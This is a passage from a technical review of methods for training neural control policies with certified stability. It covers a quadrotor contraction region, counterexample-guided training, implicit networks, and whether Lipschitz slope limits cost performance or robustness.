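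With a required decay rate of 5, all conditions held. Lowering the required rate to 0.01 gave a larger certified region, but the policy failed a final check on the ignored modes, which the training step had not included. Biazetto and colleagues then added the third mode to the model and set the rate to 0.1. The resulting policy passed, with a larger region than the first. Evaluating the network took 0.011 ms, about a thousandth of the predictive controller's time.

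The final check is flawed because it uses the sum of the squares of all the ignored modes' responses to the control. For control at the end of the rod, the coefficient of mode $n$ has magnitude $\sqrt2\,(n-\tfrac12)\pi$, so the sum is infinite. The whole profile still converges whenever the loop with the retained modes does. The policy uses only the retained modes, so the ignored ones cannot affect it. They decay on their own, and the control that excites them fades as the retained modes converge. The rejected policy may therefore have been sound. This argument would fail if the policy had to estimate the modes from a few sensors, because the ignored modes would distort the estimates.

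### Training on proven bounds

Harapanahalli and colleagues compute the training loss from bounds that hold over a whole region, whereas Jin and Lavaei's penalties covered only the visited states. The loss is the largest eigenvalue that their interval bounds allow for the matrix in the contraction condition, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative, plus a similar term that penalizes the metric $M$ for exceeding a fixed limit. If the loss reaches zero, the region is certified. Because loose bounds raise the loss, gradient descent also tightens them.

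For the ten-state quadrotor, the policy and the metric each had two hidden layers of 32 units. Training began with a region one hundredth of the final size, which was enlarged whenever the loss reached zero. The ranges of roll and pitch were each divided into ten parts, giving 100 boxes, to tighten the bounds. After 10,479 steps and 644 seconds, the certified region covered positions within 10 m, speeds within 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch within 22.5 degrees.

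This is a large region for contraction, but the guarantee for tracking a planned flight is much narrower because the trajectories have to stay inside the region. The eigenvalues of $M$ lie between 1 and 50, so the Euclidean distance to the plan can first grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. For a plan that hovers at the centre, the tightest limit is the tilt limit of 0.39 rad. Dividing it by 7 gives a guaranteed starting deviation of about 0.056 in a distance that combines metres, radians and the other units, or about 6 cm in position. Using the exact metric distance would probably allow a larger deviation.

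In simulations, the quadrotor recovered from random starting states throughout the region, even when it left the region on the way. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not limit the control actions or prove that the state stays in the region, and they leave both to future work.

### Training against counterexamples

Junnarkar and colleagues run the verifier only after training, to establish how much of the result it can prove. During training, they store the worst cases found by their gradient search, and the loss penalizes each remaining violation. The loss also penalizes values of $V$ that are too large at chosen states just outside the initial region, which pushes the region outward. When the search has found no violation for several rounds, they simulate the loop from states in a larger box and extend the training region to cover the trajectories that converge.

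The experiments separate the effects of a better verifier, a better $V$ and a better policy. The areas are in radians times radians per second, and the times include training and verification.

| | Gain bound | Time | Stability with 25% torque error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI test, initial policy | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Verifier, same policy and $V$ | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Verifier, $V$ retrained | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
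| Verifier, $V$ and policy retrained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. Retraining the policy as well as $V$ enlarges the area by only another 16 and 14 percent. However, the initial policy already came from a design method based on matrix inequalities. A policy from ordinary reinforcement learning might gain more from this kind of training, or might be a worse starting point.

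### Networks that meet a constraint by construction

It is sometimes possible to choose a form of network that cannot violate a constraint. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, do this for policies of the form

$$\eta = \phi(W\eta + Uy + b), \qquad u = Ky + V\eta + d.$$

Here $\eta$ contains the outputs of all units, which may depend on one another in loops. A feedforward network is the special case without loops. With loops, the equation may have several solutions or none. For example, with a single ReLU unit and $W = 2$, both $\eta = 0$ and $\eta = 1$ are solutions when $Uy + b = -1$, and there is no solution when $Uy + b = 1$.

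Exactly one solution exists for every measurement if the absolute values in each row of $W$ add up to less than 1. After each training step, a projection moves any row that violates this limit to the nearest permitted one, so the policy remains well defined throughout training. A saturation at the output keeps every action within the actuator's limit.

Neither measure guarantees stability. To obtain a guarantee, Calafiore and El Ghaoui propose a cycle of training a policy, testing it with a matrix inequality and, if it fails, retraining it with a penalty on the largest offending eigenvalue. They call this a heuristic and do not run it in any of their three examples. Their certified example uses a given network of two looped units on the plant $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$. The certificate gives an upper bound of $1.30x_0^2$ on a discounted cost whose exact value is $1.07x_0^2$. The example shows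 that the test can handle loops, but not that loops are useful, because removing them raises the exact cost by only 0.4 percent.

### Do slope limits cost performance or protect it?

These methods all limit how a policy may respond, and the evidence on how much this worsens performance appears to conflict. In the most direct experiment, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021, *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*) imitated a linear controller that steers a vehicle along a path in the plane and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. They computed the policy's actions at sampled states by convex optimization rather than by training a network, and limited the slope between neighbouring samples.

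With a limit of 1, the policy reproduced the expert exactly. With a limit of 0.1, it followed the path poorly. Al Makdah and colleagues then added errors of up to 0.5 to the measured state. The expert and its exact copy got worse, while the policy with the limit of 0.1 performed almost as before. Errors of that size can change this policy's action by at most 0.05, compared with about 0.26 for the expert. They conclude that performance under normal conditions may trade off against robustness. The flatter policy's small loss under measurement error doesn't make it the better policy in those conditions.

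They also give a reason why a slope limit can help a policy learn from few examples. Suppose that the nearest demonstration to some state is at a distance $\delta$, and that the policy's error at that demonstration is at most $\varepsilon$. If the policy and the expert have Lipschitz constants $\alpha$ and $\alpha^*$, then the policy's error at the new state is at most

$$(\alpha + \alpha^*)\,\delta + \varepsilon.$$

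A lower $\alpha$ reduces the first term. But once $\alpha$ falls below $\alpha^*$, the policy can no longer match the expert and $\varepsilon$ may rise.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui supply the clearest evidence that steep policies can be better. Their plant is

$$x(k+1) = 1.5\,x(k) + u(k), \qquad |u| \le 1,$$

with starting states spread evenly over $[-1,1]$ and the sum of the squared states as the cost. A linear policy that respects the actuator limit at every start can have a slope of at most 1 in magnitude, and its average cost is at least 0.417. The policy $u = -1.5x$, cut off at $\pm1$, brings every state to zero within two steps at an average cost of 0.361. On a second plant with two states, they compared a clipped linear controller with the best unclipped one that they found. The clipped controller's estimated cost was 1.36 and its gain about 3.0, against 3.35 and 0.96. In both cases the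 winner is itself a linear controller with clipping, so the advantage comes from steepness near the equilibrium and needs no elaborate network.

The lower bound of 0.417 also applies to every nonlinear policy with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Under such a policy, two starting states that differ by $d$ still differ by at least $0.5d$ after one step. The variance of the state after one step is therefore at least a quarter of the starting variance of $\tfrac13$, which adds at least $\tfrac1{12}$ to the cost.

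Nor does a flatter policy make this plant less sensitive to measurement errors. Let $u = -kx$ with $0.5 < k \le 1.5$, and let the measurement be wrong by at most a small amount $\zeta$. As long as the actuator does not saturate, the state ends up within

$$\frac{k}{k-0.5}\,\zeta$$

of zero. This is $1.5\,\zeta$ for $k = 1.5$, but $2\,\zeta$ for $k = 1$ and $6\,\zeta$ for $k = 0.6$. The flatter policy reacts less to each error, but it also corrects the plant's own growth more slowly, and on an unstable plant the second effect can dominate.

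The apparent conflict therefore depends mostly on whether the limit is above or below the slopes that the task needs. A limit above those slopes did not reduce performance in the vehicle experiment, and it can still prevent the drift towards ever steeper policies seen in the unregulated power grid run of 2018. A limit below them reduces performance and, on an unstable plant, can also reduce robustness. In practice, the limit comes from what the test can certify, and a conservative test may set it below what the task needs. In that case, a better test would improve performance as well as enlarge the certified region. None of these experiments measures how much performance is lost to obtain a certificate, which would require training a neural policy under a range of limits and reporting both its performance and its certified region.
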